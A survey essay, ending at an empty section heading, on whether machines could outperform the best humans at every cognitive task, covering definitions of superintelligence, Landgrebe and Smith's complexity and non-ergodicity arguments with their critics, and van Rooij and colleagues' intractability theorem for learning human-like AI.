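# Can Machines Be Better than the Best Human at Every Cognitive Task? The Impossibility Arguments and Their Critics

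## What the claim says and what "impossible" can mean

Superintelligence is the usual name for a hypothetical machine far more capable than people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine about as capable as a typical person at most of those tasks. A cognitive task is one in which success depends on processing information, so the term covers proving a theorem but not lifting a barbell. Usually, a task also counts only if it doesn't matter who performs it, which would exclude "become the first Norwegian to prove the theorem", but that condition is disputed.

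Since at least the 1960s some philosophers, and later some cognitive scientists and economists, have argued that no machine can match people in general, or that none can beat the best human at everything. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, call their claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI "modal and universal". Critics answer that a brain is a physical system under natural laws, so a machine could in principle do what a brain does and more. Much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "every task" and "impossible".

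### Better than whom, and at how much

In the mid-1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, reads this literally to mean that the machine far surpasses every human in every intellectual domain.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is slightly weaker. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes an intellect that is far ahead of even the cleverest people "in practically every field", and counts wisdom, social ability and creativity in science among those fields. Bostrom's later wording, which Wikipedia quotes, is "virtually all domains of interest". Both versions compare the machine with individual people. Bostrom does not count a company or the scientific community as a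 superintelligence, because neither is an intellect and both do badly at things that any one person does well; the scientific community, for example, cannot hold a conversation in real time.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, uses "AGI" informally for roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks. It defines artificial superintelligence, or "ASI", as exceeding large groups of human experts, rather than individuals, on virtually all tasks. Its example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would still do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The example limits the experts to 2010 technology because people with better tools are harder to beat. A machine that was smarter than any living scientist at practically everything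 would meet Bostrom's definition, but it would fall short of DeepMind's if a whole research field could out-think it.

Writers are careless about how many tasks the claim covers. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* defined superintelligence as vastly better than the best human at "every cognitive task". By December, the same group of forecasters had changed this to "virtually all cognitive tasks" in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The public *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, uses "essentially all".

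### One champion, many champions, or a better average

"Machines can beat the best human" can mean three different things. We can compare them in a world with two people, two machines and three tasks, each scored out of 100.

| | Proving theorems | Negotiating | Diagnosing illness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Ben | 60 | 84 | 78 | 74 |
| Machine M | 96 | 78 | 90 | 88 |
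| Machine N | 60 | 93 | 66 | 73 |

For each task, some machine beats the best human. M proves theorems better than Ana and diagnoses better than Ben, and N negotiates better than Ben. But no single machine beats the best human at every task, because Ben negotiates better than M and Ana proves theorems better than N. M still has a higher average than either person, and higher than the 84 that an imaginary person with Ana's skill at proofs and Ben's other skills would average.

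Logicians call words such as "every" and "some" quantifiers, and their order matters. "Everyone has a mother" is true, but "someone is the mother of everyone" is false. Likewise, "for every task there is a machine that beats all people at it" is a much weaker claim than "there is a machine that beats all people at every task".

How much weaker it is depends on the tasks. A box containing M and N, with a switch that passes each task to the better of the two, is itself a single machine. It scores 96, 93 and 90, and beats everyone at every task. So for a short, fixed list of tasks, having a winning machine for each task is nearly the same as having one machine that wins at all of them, provided the switch can detect which kind of task has come in. The difference is larger when the list is endless or when nobody can tell the tasks apart in advance. People can pool their skills too. Ana and Ben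 as a team would score 90, 84 and 78, which is one reason it matters whether machines are compared with individuals or with groups.

Someone has to choose the weights for an average. If negotiating counts for nine-tenths of the total and the other two tasks share the rest equally, Ben leads M by 82.5 to 79.5. Genewein and colleagues draw loosely on an average of this sort, the Legg-Hutter score, which covers all tasks that a computer program could in principle handle and gives simpler ones more weight. They point out that the theoretical agent with the highest possible average still does not come first in every environment.

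Being best at every task is called dominance, which can be strict or weak. One agent strictly dominates another if it does better on every task. It weakly dominates if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. In the table, M strictly dominates Ana (96 to 90, 78 to 50, 90 to 70) but does not dominate Ben, even weakly. If N had scored 78 at diagnosis, it would weakly dominate Ben, tying him on two tasks and beating him on one.

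Strict dominance over all people fails for a rather cheap reason. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that checkers ends in a draw when both sides play perfectly, a result that Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, recounts. A person who plays perfect checkers therefore cannot lose to any machine, however capable. Something similar holds for adding two and two, where plenty of people already have full marks. The version worth arguing about is weak dominance, and the economist Mehmet Ismail's own definition comes close to it. A superhuman machine, for Ismail, must outperform a representative human in at least one game and must never be outperformed in any, where "outperform" means getting a higher expected payoff over repeated rounds in which the players swap sides. (Ismail adds that human experts must not judge its play below average in any game.)

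Weak dominance still covers every task, which makes it far stronger than superintelligence as most people define the word. A machine that is ahead on 999 of 1,000 tasks is ahead on virtually all of them, but one person who beats it at the last task makes the claim about every task false. Or suppose that a machine has a 99.9% chance of at least matching the best human at any given task, and that the tasks are independent. Its chance of doing so on all of 1,000 tasks is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. For 10,000 tasks, the chance drops below one in 20,000. Real tasks are not independent, since a machine that is good at algebra is probably good at calculus, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly the claim gets harder to satisfy as the list of tasks grows.

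The impossibility arguments therefore have different targets. A proof that machines must lose at one contrived task would rule out Good's machine but not Bostrom's. Landgrebe and Smith deny that a machine can reach even AGI, and if they are right, superintelligence is impossible too.

### Senses of "impossible"

Beating a perfect player at checkers is impossible in the strongest sense, because the description contradicts itself. The rules of the game allow no such win, however good the computer is.

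Some feats involve no contradiction but would violate physical law. A machine on Earth cannot answer a question from Mars within a second, because no signal travels faster than light, and light takes about three minutes to travel between the planets even when they are closest. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light among the limits on any superintelligence, along with the minimum energy needed for computation and the maximum amount of information that fits into a given space.

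A problem is uncomputable if no program can solve it in every case, however much time and memory the program gets. The standard example, from Alan Turing's work in the 1930s, is deciding whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Fox holds that only two things are impossible for every machine, breaking the laws of physics and computing the uncomputable, and argues that the two are equivalent. The argument assumes the physical Church-Turing thesis, a conjecture that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory can compute anything a physical process can. If the conjecture is true, brains cannot compute the uncomputable either.

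Other problems are computable but intractable, meaning that the resources they need grow too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. A program could in principle work out perfect play in chess by following every possible sequence of moves to its end. But the number of sequences grows very rapidly with the size of the board, and Ismail thinks it unreasonable to expect a complete solution soon even for standard chess or Go.

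Something can also be impossible for human engineers even if logic and physics allow it. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of simulating a human brain from its exact physical state. Someone would have to specify the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody can get the right model, but they do not say that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if somebody had one.

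Last, a goal may be impossible to reach by one method but possible by another. As far as anyone knows, no practical method can learn to predict a good cipher's output from past examples, but someone who has the key can write a short program that produces the output without error. So if learning from data fails at a task, another way of building a machine for that task may still succeed.

These distinctions are fairly standard. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, has separate entries for undecidability, unlearnability and physical limits on inference. But people shift between these meanings in the dispute over human-level machines. When Landgrebe and Smith's book came out, the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) quoted Smith as saying that AGI lies beyond what is "even in principle achievable" by a machine.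 Four years later the pair wrote of the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models, which sounds like a limit on engineers. Rapaport objects in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) that Landgrebe and Smith have shown, at most, that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible.

A limit on machines gives people an advantage only if people escape the limit. The speed of light, for example, constrains Ana and Ben as much as it constrains M and N. Perfect chess is intractable for both people and machines, but IBM's Deep Blue still beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because it only had to play better than he did. So anyone who argues from a limit on machines to a lasting human lead must also show that human minds are exempt from that limit.

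### The positions

Three related questions can be set aside here. Showing that such machines are possible would not tell us when they might arrive or whether anyone will build them. It also would not tell us whether they would be conscious, which Bostrom's definition deliberately leaves open. Whether they would be dangerous depends on their goals and uses as well as their abilities.

Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence arises from a system too complex to model well enough for a computer to reproduce it. Some cognitive scientists argue that no method could learn a human-level mind from data with a feasible amount of computation. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) recounts the philosopher J. R. Lucas's 1961 argument that Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem puts human mathematical insight beyond any computational system. Another argument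 is that whatever makes a mind good at some tasks makes it worse at others, so no single mind can be best at all of them. Ismail and others construct tasks that a machine must lose, such as a game in which the human may read the machine's program before choosing a move. Physicalist critics argue that a brain is a physical system, that a computer can in principle simulate any such system, and that a machine could therefore do whatever a brain does. Fox and others add that if a machine can match people in general, there is no good reason to expect its abilities to stop at the human level.

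## The argument that minds are too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe trained in medicine and biochemistry and runs a German company that builds AI systems for jobs such as handling insurance claims. Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo whose work on classification led to an international standard. Both are enthusiastic about AI for limited purposes, but they think nobody will ever build a machine with the general intelligence of a person, or even of a crow.

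Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), argue roughly as follows:

1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to a person's.
2. The only way to engineer such intelligence is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system, which means imitating their behaviour.
3. To emulate a system's behaviour, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts it.
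4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. So nobody can emulate them in software, and AGI is impossible.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. The argument depends heavily on what counts as a model. Landgrebe and Smith ask for one that is "adequate" and "synoptic". The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) explains in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* that this means its predictions are accurate enough for the task at hand, so officially the model need not be exact. On this view, more computing power would not help, because a computer can only run a model that somebody has. Neural networks count as models too, and Landgrebe and Smith expect the argument to hold for any type of model that people invent later.

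In an earlier version of the argument, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) reasoned that no mathematical model can capture how people behave in dialogue, so no program can reproduce that behaviour, as an AGI would have to. The book keeps the example of conversation, and the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, highlights its discussion of how long to pause before answering someone. The right length depends on whether the occasion is a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, on the other person's social standing, and on whether they have just looked at their phone. Chatbots have since become far better at conversation than the 2019 paper would lead readers to expect. In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith count language models as partial models of a complex system, good at producing mostly correct syntax.

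### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. Most engineered devices are logic systems, while the weather, stock markets and living things are complex systems. Simon describes the seven features of complex systems that the book lists. The parts of a complex system come and go, and even the types of part can change. Different kinds of part interact in different ways, as proteins do in a cell. All four basic forces of physics act together. The system is non-ergodic, a statistical property on which the 2026 paper relies heavily. A supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. Finally, it is chaotic, so small differences at the start may lead to large differences later.

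Landgrebe and Smith think that mental events are physical events and that brains obey the laws of physics, which is partly why they believe the argument from physics doesn't refute their case. They argue that nobody can use those laws to work out what a brain will do. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare the best a computer could do to a weather forecast, which emulates the weather only in part. The book makes the same point about archaea, which are among the simplest living things. Fjelland recounts that even one of these single cells involves more than 100,000 interacting biomolecules, and that nobody has a mathematical model of the whole.

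Complex systems also react to whatever engineers put into them. The AI researcher Walid Saba (2022) gives the example of self-driving cars in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, his review of the book of the same title. However much traffic data engineers collect, people and cars may behave differently on the road once many of the cars drive themselves, and the data would then be out of date. Saba calls the book "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI".

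The argument may be circular, depending on what "complex" means. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport, Smith's colleague at Buffalo, points out that the book characterises complex systems partly as ones that people cannot model well enough for reliable technology. If that is part of the definition, it is trivially true that nobody can model a complex system, and what needs showing is that the brain is one. If the seven features define complexity instead, someone has to show that they rule out a good enough model. Simon adds that it isn't obvious that the brain has all seven. Researchers still debate how much chaos there is in a healthy brain, as opposed to a state close to the edge of chaos.

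### Ergodicity and a losing bet with a winning average

One can average a quantity that varies with time, such as a gambler's wealth, over a single very long history or across all possible histories. A process is ergodic with respect to that quantity if the two averages agree, meaning that the average over one history, (1/T)∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt, approaches the expected value E[X] as T grows. Landgrebe and Smith call a process non-ergodic if the average over one history never converges, or if there is a positive probability that it converges to something other than E[X]. The long-run average can then depend on which history occurs.

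An ergodic system cannot be divided into separate regions that its histories never leave. Landgrebe and Smith's example is an idealised bottle of water at rest. Over time, each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, unless someone shakes or heats it.

They take a second example from Ole Peters's work on economics. A gambler stakes everything on each round, which multiplies the gambler's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, which looks like growth of 5% a round. Suppose many people start with $100 and play twice. A quarter of them win both rounds and have $225, half win one and lose one and have $90, and a quarter lose both and have $36. The average is $110.25, which matches two rounds of 5% growth, but three in four players have lost money.

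Over many rounds, the typical player loses money. One win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player with equal numbers of each loses about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). After 100 rounds the average wealth is about $13,150, but a few extremely lucky players hold nearly all the money. The typical player, with 50 wins and 50 losses, has 52 cents, and about 86% of players have less than they started with.

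So an average across players can be badly misleading about any one player. But the gamble is quite easy to learn. Someone who watched a few hundred rounds would discover the two factors and the even odds, and could then work out a player's chances over any number of rounds. This is possible even though the wealth is non-ergodic, because the rule that produces it never changes. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate something like this and warn that the example "does not generalise" to complex systems, which they say lack its recurrent patterns. That caveat is reasonable, but it makes the lack of recurrent patterns the obstacle to modelling, rather than non-ergodicity alone. Landgrebe and Smith therefore have to establish separately that complex systems lack such patterns.

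### From non-ergodic processes to the failure of learning

The link to machine learning runs through two quantities. Imagine a program that predicts journey times in a city, trained on 10,000 recorded trips. Its empirical risk is its average error on those trips:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the program's prediction rule, xᵢ is the information about trip i, yᵢ is how long that trip took, n is the number of trips and ℓ measures the size of the error. The true risk, R(f), is the expected error over the distribution of trips from which the records came. Users care about the true risk, but nobody can measure it directly, so engineers estimate it from samples. This works if the trips people later use the program for come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

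Now suppose the city closes its main bridge. The program's two-minute average error on the old trips no longer guarantees anything about the new ones. Landgrebe and Smith write this condition as D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀, where D₀ is the training distribution and D₁ is the distribution in use, meaning that D₁ contains something D₀ does not. They argue that human intelligence and its environment are complex and non-ergodic, that nobody can sample them adequately, and that the inequality will therefore always hold.

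Non-ergodicity and a shift in distribution can each occur without the other, though. If engineers train a face-recognition system on daytime photographs and then use it at night, the distribution of its inputs shifts, even if nothing about faces or lighting is non-ergodic.

An example of the opposite case is a bag with two coins, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it forever. The share of heads in any one history approaches 90% or 10%, while the average over all histories is 50%, so the process is non-ergodic. But a learner who has seen many such histories faces no shift when it sees a new one. It can learn to forecast a 50% chance of heads before the first toss, 82% after one head, and almost 90% after three heads in a row. Its forecasts adapt to the coin even though its rule for making them stays fixed.

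Language models learn to do this. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, on artificial sequences whose statistical structure was known exactly. Some sequences came from non-ergodic sources, with several separate components like the two coins. In one illustration, a text is about either Harry Potter or Willy Wonka, and the model has to infer which from the words so far. As training went on, the models' error at each position converged to the theoretical minimum for a predictor that uses all the earlier context. The researchers also proved that, for sources whose statistics do not drift, a model that learns to predict the next item well will predict no worse, and usually better, as the context grows. They describe non-ergodic data as especially rich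 for this kind of adaptation, while Landgrebe and Smith's argument suggests nearly the reverse.

This doesn't refute the argument, because Riechers and colleagues deal only with new sequences from the sources on which the model trained and set aside truly new kinds of data. A better version of Landgrebe and Smith's point is that there is only one history to learn from, with one twentieth century and one record of stock prices. If all the training tosses came from the 90% coin and the next coin out of the bag is the other one, non-ergodicity does produce a shift, and the learner had no way to predict it.

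Even then, a program can succeed without a guarantee. After the bridge closes, a program that has only memorised typical times for each pair of addresses will do badly, but one that has learned how the streets connect, and gets the news about the bridge, can find another route and make a decent estimate. Neither program has a guarantee from statistical learning theory. How well a learner copes with a change depends on whether what it has learned still holds afterwards, and the inequality between D₁ ∪ D₀ and D₀ doesn't settle that. To get from the inequality to impossibility, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no learnable regularity survives the changes that matter, yet people who move to a foreign city usually find that quite a lot of what they have learned still applies.

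### Could a neural network represent a mind anyway?

Some defenders of AI respond with the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in versions published in 1989. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and choose any margin of error ε, however small. Then there is a neural network with a single hidden layer whose output stays within ε of f for every input in the set. The network has the form

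g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

where A, b and C are tables of adjustable numbers and σ is a fixed continuous function that acts on each hidden unit. Almost any σ will do, provided that it isn't a polynomial. Roughly speaking, each hidden unit adds a bend to the curve, and with enough bends a network can trace any continuous curve as closely as one likes. So if intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what the person does, some network comes close to it.

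Landgrebe and Smith give three reasons why the theorem doesn't save the opposing position. First, it shows only that suitable numbers for A, b and C exist, not that training on a finite amount of data will find them. Second, it applies to fixed functions on bounded sets, whereas living things deal with open and shifting ones. Third, it assumes there is a stable function to approximate, and they think non-ergodicity casts doubt on that.

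They are right about the first, and it refutes anyone who treats the theorem as proof that AGI is achievable, because a network might exist that no feasible amount of training could find. The other two are weaker. Behaviour that changes over time can still come from a fixed function if its input includes the past. The two-coin forecaster gives 50% at one moment and 90% at another, but always uses the same rule to get from the record of tosses to the forecast. One could likewise treat a person's next action as a function of their starting state and everything that has happened to them since, with some randomness added if necessary. A human life is finite and human senses have a limited range, so the inputs are bounded. The function would be absurdly large, but non-ergodicity does not rule it out.

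Landgrebe and Smith concede that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck". In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon (2024) complains that their book sometimes treats the universal approximation theorem as evidence of a limitation, that neural networks only fit curves. Simon replies that the ability to fit any continuous curve is remarkably useful.

### Copying a brain and matching its abilities

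The premise that an AGI must emulate the human brain is probably the easiest to doubt. Rapaport distinguishes simulating an ability from emulating it. A program simulates an ability if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, by whatever method, and emulates it if it also goes through the same steps. Two programs can sort the same list of names by different procedures, and someone who only wants the list sorted won't care which one ran. Rapaport thinks most AI researchers want simulation, and he compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. Human intelligence also varies from person to person, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range.

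The book itself describes how AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, outplayed human experts although nobody had a model of an expert's brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that Go is a closed world with fixed rules, and that success in it doesn't carry over to open-ended life. That may be true, but it still means that machines can match some human abilities without emulating a brain, and Landgrebe and Smith need a further reason to think general intelligence requires emulation. They do consider and reject some alternatives, including surgical enhancement of human brains.

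Rapaport also accuses Landgrebe and Smith of demanding perfection. They reply that they argue only that human mathematics cannot model a complex system well enough at any level of exactness, not even a parrot that meets a new situation while looking for food. The book's definition of an adequate model supports them, since it tolerates any error that makes no difference to the model's purpose. But in practice the book sets a higher standard. Rapaport quotes passages in which an AGI that replaces people in complex tasks cannot rely on inexact predictions, and in which self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers are not that reliable, and if the aim is to match people, as in the book's own definition of AGI, the car needs only to have no more serious accidents than they do.

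Simon's objection rests on the difference between predicting what a particular system will do and building another system of the same type. Nobody can forecast days ahead which houses a particular hurricane will hit, because small measurement errors grow too fast, but meteorologists can simulate hurricanes that form, move and die out much as real ones do. Likewise, Simon suggests, it may be impossible to build a copy of a particular person that makes every choice that person would make, but still possible to build another system of the same general type, which would be enough for an AGI. The book's warning that approximations of a complex system drift exponentially away from reality applies to copying a particular person. Simon acknowledges that this drift is a serious problem for people who hope to live on as software.

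In the longer paper, Simon draws a comparison with the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine. It could not reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer, but it made music that sounded different, and the Wu-Tang Clan used it. A sceptic might have concluded from its timing that it could never make music.

### Does an engineer need a model that predicts?

A further premise is that nobody can engineer a system without a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. Saba is largely persuaded by the book but thinks people can build systems they cannot model. For example, one can write a program that rewrites itself as it runs. No general method can predict what all such programs will do, but an ordinary computer can run them.

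Simon gives the example of the Game of Life, in which each square of a grid switches on or off according to a simple rule about its neighbours. Although the rule is simple, often the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it. Simon also sees several of the seven features in the training of neural networks. The network's parameters evolve, the process can get stuck in one region, and tiny differences may lead to different outcomes. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such programs are not complex systems, because they only produce output that resembles a complex system's in some respects.

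Minds may be too complex to model, but that would not show that machines can't match people at cognitive tasks, because success at a task depends on the output. If all of a program's answers on a set of tasks are as good as a person's, it has matched the person at those tasks, whatever kind of system it is.

The book, however, argues deductively that any model a computer runs is a model of a logic system, even when people use it to approximate a complex one, because every program is a combination of basic computable operations. Simon thinks this confuses the system doing the modelling with the system being modelled. A computer may be a logic system, but a process inside it can represent something that isn't, much as a paper map can represent a lake.

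Schulz and Hastings, in *What is a machine?*, accept that digital computers cannot reproduce all of human intelligence, but consider whether other artefacts could. Human intelligence evolved without a designer who could predict it. If people made artefacts that copied themselves with variations, natural selection might make them intelligent too, though Schulz and Hastings consider this unlikely and expect that it would take a very long time. They also mention an experiment in which researchers grew about 800,000 human neurons in a dish and used artificial feedback to get them to play the computer game Pong. Landgrebe and Smith respond that machines cannot evolve, because engineers design each one around a fixed set of possible states. This objection seems to depend on how they define "machine". An artefact that evolved intelligence would be an artificial intelligence even if their definition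 excluded it.

### How people cope with the same world

If no system that learns from the past can cope with a non-ergodic environment, it is puzzling that people do. Brains also learn from a finite stretch of one history, and people also face events they didn't expect.

Simon reconstructs an argument from Landgrebe and Smith's earlier work as follows. Nobody can adequately model certain complex systems by computation. The world is full of these systems, and people cope with it. If brains were computers, people could cope only by adequately modelling some of these systems. Therefore, brains are not computers. Simon replies that the argument uses "cope" in two senses. People don't cope in the sense of doing as well as someone who had adequate models of the weather and the stock market. They pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion, and most investors fail to beat the market. People do get by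 with rules of thumb, but there is no reason to think that a computer would need adequate models to do the same. Computer models of hurricanes are imperfect, but they are probably the best means people have of coping with hurricanes.

Landgrebe and Smith agree that this argument is flawed as Simon states it, and say that they did not make it in the book. Yet their 2026 paper relies on a similar contrast. They write that mathematics cannot model complex non-ergodic processes, but that the human brain can respond to them suitably "without any preparation". They use "intelligence" to mean this ability.

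This answer names the ability without explaining how the brain does it. "Without any preparation" is also hard to accept for an organ with hundreds of millions of years of evolution behind it and, in an adult, decades of experience. An adult who deals smoothly with an unfamiliar kind of emergency has years of practice with people, objects and language to draw on. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they must accept that some physical process lets brains handle novelty. They could say that brains can do this because they are complex systems, but a hurricane is also a complex system, as Simon remarks, and its complexity does not make it intelligent. Until someone identifies the process that lets brains handle novelty, nobody can say that it depends on the features that are hard to model.

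So non-ergodicity does not by itself give people an advantage over machines, since both face the same changing world with limited data. The case for a human advantage therefore depends on the claim that nobody can reproduce the way brains deal with it.

### How strong an impossibility?

Landgrebe and Smith say that by "impossible" they chiefly mean ruled out by mathematics, rather than beyond current technology or contrary to the laws of physics. One of their examples is Turing's halting problem, the problem of telling which programs eventually stop. The proof that no program can solve it goes roughly like this. Suppose some program could always decide correctly. Then one could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and does the opposite of the answer, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The first program would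 be wrong about the second, so it cannot exist.

Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book. He splits the key premise into two claims, that no known mathematics can model complex systems in the way required and that no mathematics ever could. Most of the evidence in the book, a long survey of existing methods and their failures, supports the first claim. For the second, Landgrebe and Smith say that such modelling would require discoveries more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that the advance would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and doubts that anyone before Newton and Leibniz could have foreseen calculus either.

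Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI, like a perpetual motion machine, would need a revolution in science. But a perpetual motion machine conflicts with well-tested laws about energy, and no such law forbids a good enough model of intelligent behaviour. Approximations can be very good even where exact solutions are unavailable. Simon gives the example of NASA's DART mission. In general, no exact formula exists for the motion of three or more bodies under gravity, but DART hit an asteroid 160 metres across, some seven million miles from Earth, and changed its path. Simon admits that markets and organisms are much harder to model than asteroids, and grants for the sake of argument that some complex systems cannot be modelled adequately.

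In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith say they do not think "the human mind is capable of creating mathematics" that models complex systems as a whole, even with the help of the optimisation algorithms that produce language models. This may turn out to be true, but it is a different kind of claim from Turing's. No mathematician, human or otherwise, could solve the halting problem. Landgrebe and Smith are forecasting what people will manage to invent, and evidence can count for or against that forecast. Fjelland accepts it and agrees that AGI is unattainable, because a brain is an organism and organisms are not machines. Saba is equally convinced that no known mathematics fits the mind, but does not accept Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion, because suitable mathematics might still be found in the distant future.

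## The argument that a human-level mind cannot feasibly be learned from data

Landgrebe and Smith have no proof comparable to Turing's, but Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) do offer a theorem, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, which would mean that at least one program behaves like a person, and they accept that a human-like machine may be possible in principle. But they argue that finding such a program by training a machine on examples of human behaviour is intractable, and that any system built in the next few decades is therefore astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

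### An engineer with perfect data

Van Rooij and colleagues call their result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr Ingenia, a fictional engineer who tries to build a human-like AI under ideal conditions. Ingenia can freely collect any number of examples. Each one pairs a situation with something a person did in it, such as a stranger's sneeze on a train and the words "bless you". The examples contain no errors or sampling bias, and Ingenia may use any learning method, even one that nobody has invented yet. Real engineers, who scrape much of their data from the internet, have none of these advantages. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore reason that if the task is infeasible for Ingenia, it must be infeasible for real engineers too.

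To make this precise, they write each situation s as a string of n zeros and ones, and each behaviour as a string of some other fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. The examples come from a distribution D, and K is the length of the longest program that Ingenia has room to store. The problem, AI-by-Learning, is then as follows. Given K and a way to sample from D, find a program A, no longer than K, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

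Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that, in a random situation from D, the program does something a person might do. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the score a program would get by choosing behaviours at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat that score. The examples are random, so Ingenia may get unlucky ones, and δ(n) is the probability that the learning works. Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be small, but they must be "non-negligible", which means that for large n they stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed number d.

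Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might show 30 of them in any given situation. Random choice then scores 3%. If situations are 1,000 bits long and ε(n) is 1/n², Ingenia's program needs to score only 3.0001%. If δ(n) is 1/n, Ingenia may also fail to find such a program 999 times out of 1,000. Van Rooij and colleagues made the requirement this weak on purpose, because a proof that nobody can meet it would also rule out meeting any stricter one. They also allow that every candidate program may run quickly, so the only difficulty is finding a good one.

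### From one hard problem to another

A method is tractable if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n³. For a problem of size 10, a method that takes n³ steps and a method that takes 2ⁿ steps both need about 1,000. At size 100, the n³ method needs a million steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a millisecond. The 2ⁿ method needs about 10³⁰ steps, which would take the same computer about 40 trillion years.

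Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard. NP is a class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, like a completed sudoku, even if finding them is slow. An efficient method for any NP-hard problem would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. Most specialists believe that no such method exists, but this is unproved, and the theorem depends on it.

The usual way to show that a problem is hard is a reduction, which turns a solution to it into a solution to another problem already known to be hard. For example, a machine that can square numbers can also multiply them with a little adding, subtracting and halving, because xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. For 7 × 5, it computes (144 − 49 − 25)/2 = 35. A fast way to square would therefore give a fast way to multiply, so squaring can't be much easier than multiplying.

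The known hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues admit is somewhat unnatural and has no special connection to human thought. Someone supplies a source of examples, each consisting of n bits and a label that is 0 or 1, together with a number k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

- In the perfect case, some fast program of length at most k predicts every label correctly.
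- In the chance case, no program of length at most k, fast or slow, predicts the label with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to tell which case it is. With c = 1/2 and n = 10,000, the extra term in the chance case is less than one in 10³⁰, so the program does almost no better than a coin toss. A list of examples doesn't show whether a short rule produced it, and the number of programs to try doubles with every extra bit of length. The problem's hardness follows from Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, which settled a long-standing open question about learning efficient programs.

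Now suppose that somebody had an efficient learner for AI-by-Learning. They could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance like this:

1. Give the learner the labelled examples as if they were situations and behaviours, with 0 and 1 as the only behaviours and K equal to k.
2. Test the program that the learner produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat both steps many times, and keep the program with the best score.
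4. If that program does clearly better than 50%, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

In the perfect case, a good program exists, so each run of the learner has some non-negligible probability of finding one that does better than chance. If that probability is 1%, the chance that 500 runs all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. In the chance case, no sufficiently short program has an advantage the test could detect. With a million fresh examples, the random error in a score is about 0.05 percentage points, so a program that is right 51% of the time would stand out. All these steps are quick, so an efficient learner would give an efficient method for Perfect-vs-Chance, which means the learner cannot exist if no such method does.

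### The data in the proof and the data from people

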